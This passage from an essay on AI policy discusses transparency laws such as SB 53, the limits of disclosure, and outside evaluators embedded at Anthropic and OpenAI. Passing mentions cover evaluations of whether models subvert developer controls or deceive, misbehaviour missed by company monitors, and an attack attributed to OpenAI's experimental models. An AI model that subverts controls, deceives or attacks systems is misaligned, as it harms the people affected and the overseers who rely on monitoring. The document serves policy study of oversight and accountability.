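- a systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments
- standards for what those commitments must achieve
- an easy way to update the law
- powers to respond to an emergency.

Without verification, ARI expected enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Much of what outsiders now know about broken commitments did come from a watchdog. Illinois has since addressed part of the complaint about verification with its audits. The complaint about standards is harder for supporters of disclosure to answer. ARI points out that a company could comply with SB 53 by saying that it does essentially nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant.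 A much more detailed disclosure rule would have the same gap, because a company could describe a bad safeguard thoroughly without improving it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that transparency laws should come first because premature prescriptive rules could become "safety theater", and that evidence from disclosure could support stricter laws later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* replies that Amodei also expects very powerful AI within one or two years, which leaves governments little time for a second round of laws. This does not refute his worry about bad rules, but if lawmakers will get only one or two chances to learn from disclosures, the first law should require specific ones.

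*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which led to SB 53's "trust but verify" approach, does not treat disclosure as enough. In a passage that ARI quotes, it cites tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the evidence, and calls for independent checks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the dilemma this approach is meant to ease: acting too early may entrench bad policy, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They expect California's early choices, including the level of detail in frameworks, to shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

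On their reasoning, a framework needs enough detail to produce verifiable evidence. But the detail in a framework consists of promises, and a developer is easier to penalize for breaking a precise promise than a vague one. Lawmakers could avoid some of this risk by asking for the detail in the report on each model instead. A statement such as "We tested version 3 on 4 March" describes a past event, so although it may be false, the company cannot break it later by forgetting a retest.

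### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development at the frontier and proposed, as a first step, giving outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. An on-site evaluator can compare a company's description with what the company is doing, without publishing either.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun an arrangement with METR. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its findings, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive information.

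These terms improve on earlier ones. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they had only the internal version of the report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but when a company holds a veto, readers can't know how many other reviews never appeared.

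The deeper access has already revealed something that the public documents obscured. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's public report described a significant but less than twofold speed-up in the company's research, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence accurately summarized the central estimate, but a reader could easily have imagined a factor of 1.3.

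METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's related assessment of research speed. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

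Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that the company can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

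METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public, which is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. But while METR can say that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold, it has no authority to make the company do anything about it.

OpenAI chose four organisations for a narrower arrangement, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November. Their tasks differ considerably:

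- Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception.
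- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is writing mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of those requests and OpenAI's answers. It describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

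The most important restriction is that Transluce may test at least one internal-only model but may not publish any results about it. OpenAI's experimental models carried out the Hugging Face attack, so the restriction keeps the public from learning about the type of model that has caused the most trouble. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings, so at least somebody with authority over the company will see them.

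Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo may tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency". Apollo needs this right because it cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently (Apollo, quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

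Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Transluce's description of its access supports his argument. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

### Four designs for one classifier

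The developer of the hypothetical classifier could publish a statement or results, give the regulator a confidential file on its methods, or allow outside evaluators access.

| Design | What someone learns | What leaks | Box-ticking | Gaming | Ossification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The developer says it has a safeguard | Almost nothing | The same sentence appears for every model | Wording too vague to be false | Little, as there is little to become outdated |
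| Public results | The classifier blocked 98.5% of dangerous requests in a stated test | Hints about which attacks work, if the results are detailed | The developer repeats an easy test | It trains on similar requests, or cites a result for an old threshold | The same test stays in use after models outgrow it |
| Confidential method file | The training examples were all in English, and the threshold changed in June | Trade secrets and weaknesses, if officials are careless or hackers get in | Staff copy the text from the last model's file | The developer omits a change or buries it | The headings favour older kinds of safeguard |
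| On-site access | Whether the file matches the classifier in use | More secrets, but to fewer people | Evaluators see only prepared documents | The developer narrows the scope or picks friendly evaluators | Evaluators repeat the checks they already know |

The public learns most directly from the results, but these would mislead anyone who did not know that the threshold had changed. The file would show the change if the developer had recorded it honestly. Even if the developer had not, an evaluator with access to the software's change history could find it, as long as the agreed scope included the classifier.

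If five developers each release four models a year and write 500 pages about each, the regulator would receive 10,000 pages a year. At 20 pages an hour, one person could read them all in only 500 hours, or about three months. Following up the doubtful passages would take much longer and need more expertise.

Embedded evaluators have that expertise, but there are few of them. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter as well as access. Tests are hard to repeat when only one team can see the evidence. An evaluator's conclusions can also go out of date as fast as test results, so Brundage and colleagues want those conclusions to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. They rank audits at four levels of assurance, the highest of which could rule out significant deception by the company,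 but they do not think the top two are feasible yet.

The file and the visit work better together than separately. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them, which requires claims specific enough to be wrong. If the classifier's file contained 50 claims, five of them false, evaluators who checked ten at random would have about a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim, and the developer could not know in advance which ten they would pick. If only one claim were false, the chance would fall to 20 per cent. Checking claims in the file would never reveal a change that the developer had left out of it, so the evaluators would also need some time to look at whatever they liked.
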